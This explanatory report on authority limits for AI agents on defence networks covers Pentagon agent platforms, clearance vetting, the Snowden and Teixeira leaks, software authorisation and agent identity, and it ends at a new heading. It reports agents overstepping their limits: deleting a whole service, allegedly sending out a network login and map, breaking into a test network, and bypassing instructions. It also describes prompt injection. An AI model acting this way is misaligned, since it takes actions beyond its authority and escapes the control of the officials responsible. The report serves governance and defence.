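# Authority limits for AI agents in defence and intelligence networks

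## AI agents in defence networks and the kinds of limit placed on them

Armed forces and intelligence agencies restrict what each person and machine on their networks may see and do. A clerk needs a clearance to read secret material, a program needs an official's approval before it runs on a military network, and an officer needs a superior's authority before ordering many kinds of action. Governments wrote these rules for people and for software that did the same thing every time. In 2026, AI agents joined these networks in large numbers as a different kind of user. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools rather than only answering questions.

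Most of the public record on AI agents in defence networks and their limits comes from the United States. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, now lets all of its roughly three million personnel build their own agents.

### What an agent consists of

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from May 2026, gives a detailed official description of AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with its counterparts in the rest of the "Five Eyes" intelligence partnership: the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. According to the guidance, an agent contains a large language model (the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT), tools, external data sources, memory and a planning procedure. It also has permissions,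 which determine what the tools may access.

An agent's parts work in a loop. For example, a staff officer might ask an agent for a report on last week's exercise. The surrounding software sends the model the request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model outputs text in a set format that names a tool and how to use it, such as to search the exercise folder. If the agent's permissions cover that folder, the software runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit that the operator set. Memory carries notes from one task to the next.

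In this arrangement the model only produces text. The software around it opens files or sends emails, using the passwords and permissions it was given. An administrator can therefore set limits in that software that do not depend on the model behaving well.

An AI agent can run on the same model as a chatbot, but its text goes to a tool instead of a person, so a mistake may delete a file before anyone reads the text. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it. Some agents can also start other agents to handle parts of a job.

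Military networks have run fixed scripts, such as backup scripts, for decades. Like agents, these scripts act without a person at each step, but a programmer wrote every step in advance, so an official can read the script and work out what it will do. An agent receives an aim in ordinary language, often an incomplete one, and the model picks the steps as it goes, so an official can't find them beforehand by reading the code. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the same prompt can lead to different actions on different occasions. In their example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require a restart.

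### The networks and what agents do on them

The US military separates information partly by carrying it on different networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified but sensitive traffic and connects to the public internet, according to an archived official factsheet, *Network Services (NS)*. SIPRNet carries information up to the secret level. JWICS, which mainly serves intelligence work, carries top secret information, including compartments, which are subsets open only to people admitted by name. Special access programmes add further restrictions.

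Commercial AI models usually run in cloud data centres, for which the Pentagon uses a scale of "Impact Levels". Level 5 is the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026).

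On unclassified networks, agents mostly do staff work, though some do more technical tasks. An Army team worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division to build an agent that cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, the team's leader said in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Another agent, for the White House's World Cup task force, cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reported that the command is building what its commander calls an "agent workforce" for the Army's part of the defence network.

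Less is public about work closer to operations. During the 2026 war with Iran, specialists at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 apps in two weeks inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's data and AI platform. They used a Palantir product that coordinates AI agents. One tool summarised State Department cables on matters such as overflight restrictions. Another gave the commander a summary of the past day in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken hours for four or five people. These figures come from one official's interview, retold in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). Its reporters found no second source for the number of apps, and the article does not give the network's classification. All the time savings here are officials' own estimates, given without error rates.

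### GenAI.mil and Agent Designer

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. On 10 March 2026 the Pentagon added Agent Designer, a Google tool that builds an agent to perform a task the user describes in plain language. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* said that all personnel could build agents "with absolutely no coding experience needed" and share them with their teams "for immediate deployment".

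The launch statement describes operators generating after-action reports, analysts turning images into memos, and comptrollers building apps to analyse financial data. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, also lists action-item summaries and draft award submissions. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that agents that draft a "staff estimate", a formal account of what an operation would require, were among the most popular by April (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, 2026). The Pentagon expects a person to review such drafts before submitting them. Officials use "agent" and "custom AI assistant" interchangeably, and some of these agents are probably little more than a chatbot with saved instructions.

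The same official said that users had built over 103,000 agents by mid-April, less than five weeks after the launch, and had run more than 1.1 million sessions, the most precise count available. A session is one user running one agent once. A named official, Jacob Glassman, gave a round figure of 100,000 agents in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026).

Later counts are larger and vaguer. The War Department's press release of 1 May, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gave the number as "hundreds of thousands of agents". In June the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office repeated the phrase and put the platform's users at over 1.6 million (CDAO, 2026). In July, however, *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the head of that office gave the number of agents as "more than 100,000". The highest figure, over half a million, comes from the supplier in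 Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page that Google sponsored.

Defence personnel appear to have built well over 100,000 agents, and probably several times that number. The April figures average about 11 sessions per agent, but a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions in a week, so a large share must have run once or twice and then sat idle. Idle agents still matter for security if they keep their permissions.

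### Capability, access and authority

An agent's capability, access and authority determine what it can and should do on a network. Capability is what the agent could do if nothing restricted it. Access is its ability to reach a system or a piece of information. Authority is its recognised right to make a decision or take an action.

An AI agent that looks after the servers on an air base might have the capability and access to shut one down, but not the authority. It has the capability because its model can write the shutdown command, and it has access because the software around the model holds the administrator's password. The decision to take the server offline belongs to the duty officer, who may well not have the password but knows that a squadron is using the server to plan that night's flights. If the agent shuts it down without the officer's approval, it exceeds its authority even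 though every password check worked as designed.

In a similar civilian case, first reported by the *Financial Times* and retold by Breaking Defense, an Amazon Web Services agent called Kiro was assigned to upgrade a software service and reportedly deleted the whole service to start again. It could do so without asking a person, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

Computers enforce access well, because a password either works or fails. Authority is set out in orders, regulations and job descriptions, and a computer enforces it only if somebody translates it into permissions. Organisations tolerate people having far more access than authority. Plenty of administrators could read their commander's email, but training, habit and the prospect of punishment mostly stop them. None of these restrains an agent in the same way, and an agent cannot be court-martialled. Its instructions are a weak substitute,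 since the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that agents may bypass even system-level instructions to reach an objective.

A capable AI agent can also break into systems it has not been given access to. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Nobody had given the models a login or planted a way in.

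The conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off their safeguards, that no human or AI defenders responded, and that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services more easily than AISI intended. An official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The test network, which simulated a small company, was also very different from SIPRNet. But an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time on the same network. This suggests that a barrier that stops an agent today may fail after the supplier next upgrades the agent's model, even if the network and the agent's permissions stay the same.

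### Allied advice and the Pentagon's plans

The Five Eyes agencies' main advice is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give it broad or unrestricted access.

When Agent Designer launched, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that agents would start on unclassified networks, where most users are, and "then we'll get to classified and top secret" (Bloomberg, *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work*, 2026). By May eight companies had agreed to supply AI for Levels 6 and 7. In September Michael's deputy, James Mazol, said that the most advanced commercial models would spread to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programmes (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026). Mazol was speaking of models in general and gave no dates for agents.

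Taken literally, the advice rules this out, because information on a classified network is sensitive by definition. It arguably also rules out some current uses. Level 5 is for sensitive unclassified data, and one of the Pentagon's examples for Agent Designer is turning images marked as such into memos. The NSA, which co-wrote the guidance, is part of the Department of Defense.

The guidance is not binding, and elsewhere in it the agencies recommend widening an agent's access and independence in stages, as its record justifies. The Pentagon may simply be at a later stage of that process, but its officials have mostly published counts of users and agents, which don't show whether the agents stayed within their limits. Robert Malpass, a deputy in the Chief Digital and AI Office, credited a test team with working on the safety and reliability of AI workflows, but Breaking Defense quotes no results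 from that work.

### The limits an action passes through

Whether agents can safely move to more sensitive work depends on several limits, which different officials and different machines apply at different moments. The air base agent's command to shut down a server would meet them in roughly this order:

1. Admission to the network. An official has to accept the risk of running the agent's software there at all.
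2. Identity. The agent logs in, either as itself or under the account of the person it works for. If it borrows an account, the records may not show which of the two acted.
3. Information. The agent reads server logs, and perhaps messages from people it has no reason to trust. Other rules cover what it may read, combine and pass on.
4. Permission to act. The server checks whether this identity may issue a shutdown command. It does not check whether tonight is a bad night for one.
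5. Approval. The duty officer may have to agree first, which helps only if the officer has the time and the knowledge to refuse.
6. Monitoring. Someone, or some other program, watches what the agent does and can withdraw its permissions. A shutdown takes seconds, so this limit often works too late for the first mistake and in time for the second.
7. Responsibility. Afterwards a person has to answer for the shutdown: the officer, the agent's builder, the official who admitted it to the network, or the company that supplied the model.

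## How people and contractors are granted access

Before the duty officer and the administrators at an air base can log in to a secret network, the government spends weeks or months deciding whether to trust them. A favourable decision gives them a security clearance at one of three levels, which match the classification of the information: confidential, secret and top secret. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, also requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know before they can see classified information.

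### From sponsorship to removal

A person can apply for a clearance only if an agency, or a company that already holds a clearance, sponsors them for a job that requires one. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and police records. Investigators, mostly from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, compare the answers with official records and, for the higher levels, interview people who know the applicant. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent*, a list of vetting policies, includes separate directives on polygraph tests and on the use of public social media posts.

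An adjudicator, a trained official, then decides whether the applicant is an acceptable risk. Adjudicators across the executive branch use the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent. The 13 guidelines include allegiance, foreign influence, finances, alcohol, criminal conduct and past handling of protected information. Adjudicators weigh all of this together, including how serious and recent any misconduct was, how old the person was at the time, and whether it is likely to happen again. An applicant who ran up debts during an illness and is paying them off will probably do better than one who lied about a smaller debt. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant.

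The Security Executive Agent writes in the guidelines that "no amount of oversight or security procedures can replace the self-discipline and integrity" of the person holding the secrets, and acknowledges that there is no positive test for allegiance, only warning signs.

A successful applicant signs a non-disclosure agreement, a contract with the government that outlasts the job and sets out the criminal penalties for leaking. After that, they must still have a need to know each piece of information. Traditionally, the person who holds a document decides whether a colleague needs it for an official task, which worked when documents were kept in safes. For the most sensitive intelligence, newer standards also make readers responsible for acquiring only what their own jobs require.

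For each compartment, a security officer also admits people by name, briefs them on the special rules and has them sign a further agreement.

Until recently, investigators reinvestigated most clearance holders only every five or ten years. Continuous vetting has largely replaced that cycle. Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records now alert officials to events such as an arrest. Holders also have to report certain events themselves, such as foreign travel. If a serious concern arises, officials can suspend access immediately and decide on the clearance later. A contractor's employee can contest the loss of a clearance under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), which applies the same guidelines.

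Britain's vetting levels differ partly in how much unsupervised access they allow. The Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a set of pre-employment checks, is enough for most government work, and a Counter-Terrorist Check covers posts close to public figures or vulnerable sites. Someone who has passed a Security Check can regularly see secret material and occasionally see top secret material under supervision. Regular unsupervised access to top secret material requires Developed Vetting, which adds an in-depth interview and closer financial checks. The Security Check thus accepts supervision in place of some vetting, which is probably the nearest precedent for letting an unvetted AI agent handle sensitive material while a person watches.

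### Contractors and their companies

Contractors' employees go through the same vetting as civil servants, but their company needs a clearance too. The rules are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)*, Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A company must be located in the United States or its territories, have a record of lawful conduct, and employ enough cleared people to run its security programme. The company's senior manager, facility security officer and the official in charge of its insider threat programme must also have clearances.

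Officials then look at foreign ownership, control or influence, which means checking whether a foreign shareholder, lender or customer could steer the company in a way that exposes secrets or disrupts classified work. A company with a foreign stake can still be eligible if, for example, its foreign parent hands its voting rights to cleared American citizens and stays out of the business. *DoDM 5220.32, Volume 2* (2014) contains the Department of Defense's procedures for such cases.

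A company clearance covers the supplier's owners, managers and staff but not its AI model, so a supplier could pass every check and still deliver a model that behaves badly.

A company clearance also does not stop an employee from bringing in their own agent. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'*, which retells a Wired report from October 2026, describes an Accenture contractor who allegedly gave a personal Claude Code agent a login to NIPRNet to write code. According to Wired's unnamed source, the agent had access for two months and sent the login details and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, and the Department of Defense would not comment. If the source is right, vetting the contractor did not limit the agent, which had the contractor's access without going through any of the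 same checks.

Contractors also face a limit on authority. Under the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998, some functions are "inherently governmental", meaning so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. These include using discretion in applying government authority and making value judgements on the government's behalf. Whatever their clearance, contractors may not command troops, direct intelligence operations or award government contracts, but they may normally gather information and give advice.

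A supplier's agent that compares bids and drafts a recommendation is doing what contractors already do. If the agent picks the winner and places the order, the supplier is arguably performing a governmental function, even if none of its employees knew about the purchase. An official's signature does not necessarily change that. In a 2011 policy letter, the White House's procurement office told agencies that contractors may exercise some discretion if the government sets the range of acceptable decisions in advance and oversees them meaningfully. An official who approves 200 agent recommendations in an afternoon is probably not providing meaningful oversight.

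The rule on contractors seems not to apply if the government runs the agent itself, because officials can then describe it as a tool that a federal employee uses, like a spreadsheet. The same choice by the same model could therefore be lawful on a government server and unlawful when a supplier provides the model as a service. Both texts were written with human contractors in mind, and the distinction they draw is a poor guide to how much to let software decide.

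### Edward Snowden and the two-person rule

System administrators are hard to restrict because they create accounts, repair servers and move other people's files. They can therefore often open far more than they have reason to read. An air base's AI agent has the same access if it holds an administrator's password.

Edward Snowden, a contractor with this kind of access, became a system administrator at the National Security Agency's Hawaii site in early 2012, working for Dell, and began mass downloads that July. By the time he flew to Hong Kong in May 2013, he had removed about 1.5 million documents from the agency's internal network and JWICS, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016).

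None of Snowden's methods required advanced skills. He started with two ordinary bulk-download programs that the NSA kept on its classified networks for administrators, and wrote short scripts to feed them lists of internal web pages. He then used his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' personal drives. Where he lacked access, he asked several co-workers for their login credentials and used those. He got the files out by exploiting a loophole in how his desktop computer was set up. Since his job involved moving large amounts of data between servers, the copying set off no alerts. A fellow administrator noticed that his drive was unusually full and asked why, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties.

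Vetting also had gaps. Snowden had earlier worked at the CIA, where his supervisor recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour in about half a year. The contractor that reinvestigated him in 2011 never spoke to his CIA supervisors. But the House Intelligence Committee found it unclear whether the NSA would have treated him differently if it had known more when it took him on.

The limit on what one administrator could do alone was the control that failed most clearly. The committee concluded that fairly simple measures would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he took: automatic detection of bulk downloads, disabled USB ports and disc drives, and a requirement for two people to approve transfers to removable media.

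The Intercept's *Newly declassified House intel report on Snowden is rifled with obvious falsehoods* (2016) reported that Snowden rejected the House intelligence committee's account and that the journalist Barton Gellman had also criticised it. The committee's staff interviewed neither Snowden nor his co-workers and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. But the errors The Intercept describes concern his injuries and education, not how he copied the files.

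A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive act, so that a rogue insider needs an accomplice. The US military has long used such rules for nuclear weapons. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the committee directed the NSA to apply one to its most powerful administrators and some of those in the tier below. The NSA also drew up 40 security measures of its own.

The Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven of these in 2016, three years after the leak. The NSA had sorted its administrators into tiers according to the access they needed, but two-person control of its data centres was only partly in place, and auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. The NSA had not reduced the number of privileged users. It did not know how many there had been before the leak because it no longer had the manual spreadsheet it had used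 to count them. After it made users reapply, the number of privileged users rose steadily. The NSA replied that it had made extensive progress in a short time and could not eliminate the risk from insiders.

If the NSA struggled to count its human administrators, counting agents will be harder, and officials already give conflicting totals for GenAI.mil.

The two-person rule also works less well with a pair of agents. It works with people because the second person has independent judgement and a career to lose. Two agents on the same model may well make the same mistake or follow the same malicious instruction, so the second check adds much less protection than it appears to. Even among people, the rule depends on the second person paying attention, and Snowden's colleagues gave him their credentials when he asked.

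### Jack Teixeira and need to know

Jack Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computers for an intelligence unit at Otis Air National Guard Base. He had held a top secret clearance with access to compartmented information since June 2021. His job required access to JWICS as a system, but not to the intelligence stored on it. From about February 2022 he posted classified material to a chat group on Discord, first as retyped text and then as photographs of documents. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a federal court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

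His unit had plenty of warning. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four incidents in about seven months:

- In July or August 2022 a colleague saw Teixeira viewing intelligence that he did not need. His supervisor heard about it, but nobody wrote it down.
- In September a colleague saw him copying from intelligence reports onto a sticky note. Someone told him to shred it, and nobody checked what it said or whether he did.
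- In October he asked very detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer others using what seemed to be top secret information. His superiors ordered him to stop his "deep dives".
- In January 2023 a colleague caught him at it again.

After the fourth incident, members of the squadron gave security officials a heavily watered-down account and withheld the written memos. The Air Force Inspector General found that three people who understood their duty to report deliberately did not report in full. Some feared that security officials would "overreact". Proper reports would probably have ended the leak several months earlier. According to the Secretary of the Air Force Public Affairs' *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure*, investigators found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was passing anything on. The Air National Guard disciplined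 15 people.

The need-to-know rule failed, and so did the reporting that was supposed to back it up. Many in the unit believed that a clearance and a JWICS account gave them approval to read whatever they could find there. Commanders made this worse by encouraging computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. Teixeira could be alone for hours on night shifts, and nobody monitored what he printed. His valid account gave him access to JWICS, and limiting his reading to what he needed for his job depended on him and the people around him.

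An agent with broad search permissions is in a position similar to Teixeira's. It may open hundreds of files to answer one question, and no colleague sees it taking notes. Software can log every file the agent opens, which Teixeira's unit did not do for him, but someone has to review the logs. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* reports a Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency finding that 44% of the organisations it surveyed had little or no view of what their AI agents did, but the article does not describe the sample.

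### Treating an agent like a cleared employee

A common proposal is to manage agents as if they were staff. TechFinitive's *Treat AI agents like you treat your colleagues* argues that agents need identities of their own, as engineers do. Some also see agents as potential insider threats. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) points out that official definitions of insider risk are based on authorised access to information, networks and people, and argues that AI models in defence increasingly have access to all three. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told federal agencies that an agent could be "the most dangerous insider threat you're ever going to face" (MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*). Illumio sells products meant to contain such threats, but the Snowden case supports the basic point that a valid login is little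 guide to what its holder will do.

The proposal works well for accounts and records. Giving each agent its own identity, narrow permissions and an activity log is sensible, and an agent with its own login doesn't hold a contractor's password that could leak. The same advice also applies to any program on a network. A clearance goes further because it lets an agency trust someone's discretion in decisions that no rule or permission covers.

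An agent may not exercise discretion as an employee would. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional software would stop, because renewals fall outside its rules. An agent may infer that renewing helps with its task and try to pay. Although OpenAI has an interest in presenting agents as colleagues, it advises companies not to treat an agent's identity as equivalent to an employee's.

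An AI agent is in some ways easier to vet than a person, because testers can run the same scenario thousands of times and an agent has no gambling debts or relatives abroad. But the results apply only to the model, instructions and tools tested, and the supplier may replace the model a month later. A foreign intelligence service may need years to recruit an employee but might redirect an agent with one document containing hidden instructions (a "prompt injection"). Vetting errors also spread further with agents, because misjudging an applicant lets in one bad employee, while a flaw in a widely used model is present in every agent built on it.

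IBM's *A guide to agentic AI security* describes the comparison of AI agents to insiders as largely helpful, but notes that firms, unlike most employers, are often responsible for their agents' education. In principle this is an advantage, since a developer can retrain a model that behaves badly. A military unit that uses a commercial model usually can't retrain it and has to rely on the supplier.

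For these reasons an agent is better compared to a visitor without a clearance, whom staff escort and keep away from open safes. Most of the controls on cleared people rely on something that an agent lacks or has only in part:

| Control | What it relies on in people | Does an AI agent have an equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and adjudication | A life history that helps predict conduct | Partly. Test results and logs help, until the model, instructions or tools change |
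| Allegiance guideline | Loyalty to the country | None that anyone can verify |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Fear of prison, dismissal and disgrace | No. Only the people and companies behind the agent have something to lose |
| Need to know | Knowledge of the rules and the will to follow them | Partly. A model can recite the rule, but permissions have to enforce it |
| Admission to compartments | A named person who understands the briefing | Partly. An access list can name an agent, but a briefing does not bind it |
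| Two-person rule | A second person who notices problems and can refuse | Little, if both agents use the same model |
| Continuous vetting and colleagues' reports | Warning signs, and people willing to report them | Partly. Logs can be more complete than colleagues' memories, if someone reviews them |
| Company clearance | Trustworthy owners and managers | No. It covers the supplier but not the model |
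| Inherently governmental functions | A federal employee who makes the decision | No. An agent can advise, but an official has to decide |
| Removal | Staff who know which accounts to close | Yes, if someone knows every account and copy of the agent |

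## How software is approved to run and whose authority an agent uses

Software on American military networks needs its own approval, separate from the clearance of the person using it. This approval is called an authorisation to operate, and a named official grants it by formally accepting the risk of running the system. Once the software is on the network, each time it opens a file or sends a command, the server receiving the request checks whose identity the request carries and what that identity is allowed to do. AI agents complicate both the approval and the identity check, because an agent's behaviour can change after the official has approved it and because an agent usually acts for somebody else.

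### Authorisation to operate

The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) sets out a seven-step process. The team that owns a system prepares by working out who will use it and what information it will hold. The team then categorises the system by the harm that would follow if someone read the information, altered it or made it unavailable. It uses that category to select security controls, such as logging and password rules, and puts them in place. Assessors test whether the controls work. An authorising official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the team monitors the system for as long as it runs.

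Authorising officials must be government personnel who know the technology. They can delegate the paperwork but not the decision whether to approve a system. The Department of Defense advises choosing them from the senior leaders of the organisation that needs the system, not only from its IT staff, so that they weigh the mission as well as security. They read the security plan, the assessors' report and a list of known weaknesses with plans for fixing them. They can approve the system, approve it with conditions, allow only testing, or refuse, and they can revoke an approval at any time.

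A senior committee, rather than a local official, can accept a risk on behalf of the whole department, and a unit that receives the system is then not allowed to refuse to deploy it. If the committee did this for an agent platform, a base would have to host it even if its own security staff had doubts.

Each approval covers what lies inside an "authorisation boundary". For the air base agent, that might be the server that hosts it, the software around the model, and the logs. If the agent exchanges data with a system outside the boundary, the owners need a written agreement on which data will cross it. The agreement also helps the network's defenders, who might otherwise mistake the agent's traffic for an intruder's.

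### Impact levels for cloud services

If a commercial model runs in a supplier's cloud, the department approves the cloud before it approves the system that runs there. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the military's IT, assesses the cloud service and gives it a provisional authorisation. The authorising official of the organisation that wants to use the service then uses DISA's work as a basis for their own decision.

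Impact levels set how strict the cloud assessment is. Level 2 covers public information, and a cloud service qualifies if it has passed FedRAMP, the federal government's general approval programme for cloud services. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records, and requires extra military controls. The scale has no Level 1 or 3 because the department merged them into the others about a decade ago.

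An impact level describes the data and the hosting. A Level 5 approval means that a cloud can safely hold sensitive data, but it doesn't determine whether an agent in that cloud should be able to email the data to someone. The Department of War's software guidance does link impact levels to what agents may do. In its *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a working group recommends that teams above Level 2 limit agents to suggesting or drafting until the teams have tested their safeguards on the kind of data involved.

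### What an approval can miss

Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), an AI model does not need its own authorisation, but the computers and software that host it do. The model goes through a lighter "Assess Only" check, and the results are added to the host's paperwork. Adding a model to an approved system "will typically not require a new system authorization", though the authorising official makes the final decision. A change in the level of risk should lead to a new decision.

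The guide treats the model as one component among many, which is reasonable for a model that sorts photographs into categories. In an agent, the model picks the steps, so replacing it can change what the whole system does even if every other component stays the same. A unit that replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra might record the change as a routine update, even though Sol failed to break in during the UK AI Security Institute's test and Astra succeeded. The guide calls for vulnerability and code scans whenever a team adds a model, but these scans look for known software flaws, and both models could pass them.

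The guide also says authorising officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although they should consider performance figures in their decisions. For most software, security and performance are separate questions, but an agent that misreads an order and deletes a folder has both performed badly and caused a security incident.

An agent's tools can also change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that some tools load new code while they run, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names close to those of legitimate ones. They recommend a list of approved tools and versions, with regular checks. Such a list blocks unapproved tools, but an agent can still combine approved ones in ways that the approving official may not have considered, such as reading a file with one tool and sending its contents with another.

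An agent's written instructions matter as much as its code. The Pentagon working group says that files defining an agent's behaviour must fit within the system's authorisation boundary or trigger a formal update. It also wants teams to restrict who can edit these files, because an attacker could use them to change how the agent behaves. A software team with five agents can manage this, but on GenAI.mil, users write such instructions for every agent they build. No authorising official could have read them all, so the approval presumably covers the platform and lets users build freely within it.

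### Continuous authorisation and the 2026 software rules

The Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct in September 2025 to replace its existing risk framework (Department of War, 2025). It complained that approvals were slow and went out of date, and criticised the old framework's static checklists and "snapshot in time" assessments. The new construct has five phases, from design to operations, and automated monitoring begins when a system goes into use.

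The construct builds on continuous authorisation, which the department had already introduced for some software teams. A team with continuous authorisation keeps its approval, without reapplying every few years, for as long as it can show that it monitors the system, actively defends it and develops its software securely. This should suit agents better than periodic review, because a supplier may update a model several times a year.

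Continuous authorisation will work for an agent only if the evidence covers what the agent does. A dashboard can show that every server has the latest patches while an agent on one of them sends wrong figures to a headquarters. As of its July 2025 guide, the Department of Defense had not settled the criteria for granting an AI system continuous authorisation.

The newest rules are in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September. It covers AI in software development:

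- Developers stay accountable for code that AI writes, and must treat it as "unverified input".
- A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety.
- Staff may not enter non-public information into generative AI services unless the service runs on the department's own systems and has approval.
- Suppliers of approved tools must guarantee by contract that they will not train outside models on government data, and must allow audits.
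- Teams must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software.

These rules would forbid what the Accenture contractor allegedly did with a personal coding agent. Investigators can also use the record of model versions to find every program that a faulty model helped to write.

But most of the AI rules cover AI that writes code, which a person can inspect before it runs. An agent that moves files or answers emails takes actions that usually nobody can inspect beforehand. The closest rule for such agents requires performance benchmarks for each "AI-enabled capability", which must be met before deployment and monitored afterwards. If units apply it seriously, this rule could catch a model update that makes an agent worse. The instruction also covers platforms for building software without code, which arguably include Agent Designer, but it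 does not specify whether each agent a user builds counts as a separate capability.

In June 2026, Brian Hermann, who runs DISA's cyber programmes, said that AI tools should make some defensive decisions on the spot, because adversaries use AI too. But the department still has to work out how those could be "accredited decisions", and how to be sure that an adversary has not hijacked the tool, according to Hermann in MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine Defense Work*. Authorising officials know how to approve a system, but none of the rules above explains how to approve the decisions it will make later.

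### Three ways to identify an agent

Once an agent is on the network, it needs some identity to log in with. Organisations have three main options.

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to use its user's login. This has the advantage that the agent can't reach anything the user can't. But it has all of the user's access even for a small task, and the logs attribute its actions to the user. Edward Snowden's use of colleagues' credentials created a similar problem.

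Several agents or programs may instead share a service account, a login that belongs to no particular person. Administrators like these accounts because a program keeps working when an employee leaves. Over time the account tends to collect every permission any of its programs has ever needed. The logs show only the account, and changing a leaked password can break every program that uses the account.

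The agent can also have its own digital identity. The US military calls a device, program or service with such an identity a non-person entity.

| | User's login | Shared service account | Own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Everything the user can | Everything that any program on the account needs | What an administrator assigned to it |
| What the logs show | The user | The account | The agent, and also the user if each request names both |
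| How to cut it off | Lock out the user or end the session | Disable the account for every program | Revoke one agent's credentials |
| Typical failure | Nobody can tell the person from the agent | Permissions pile up | Nobody keeps track of thousands of identities |

The Five Eyes agencies favour the last option. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. A digital certificate ties a name to a public key, and the agent proves the name is its own by using the matching private key, which it never sends to anyone. Under their guidance, agents and services prove their identities to each other this way before they exchange anything.

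The organisation should also keep a registry of its agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any unregistered agent or key. The Pentagon would find this rule hard to follow, given its conflicting counts of agents. But it is probably the most useful rule in the guidance, since an organisation can't withdraw permissions from an agent it doesn't know about.

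Before AI agents, military offices used "robotic process automation", software robots that click through forms and copy data between programs in a fixed order. Some ran under the login of the employee who started them. Others ran overnight with nobody present, so they couldn't use an employee's smart card and PIN. The Department of Defense already issued certificates to equipment such as web servers, and it began issuing them to these robots too. A human sponsor applied for each certificate and was responsible for its use. The department drew on an earlier security analysis of software robots when it wrote its 2025 AI guide.

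An AI agent could also have a certificate and a sponsor, but its sponsor couldn't work out which permissions it needs by reading a script, as a software robot's sponsor could. The certificate would stay valid even after a model update changed how the agent behaves. The Five Eyes agencies suggest that agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. This would detect tampering with the software around the model, but the proof may not cover the model itself if it runs on a supplier's computers.

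Civilian standards were at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents and asked for comments by 2 April. NIST proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. Such a demonstration can influence later standards, but organisations do not have to follow it.

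### Delegated permission

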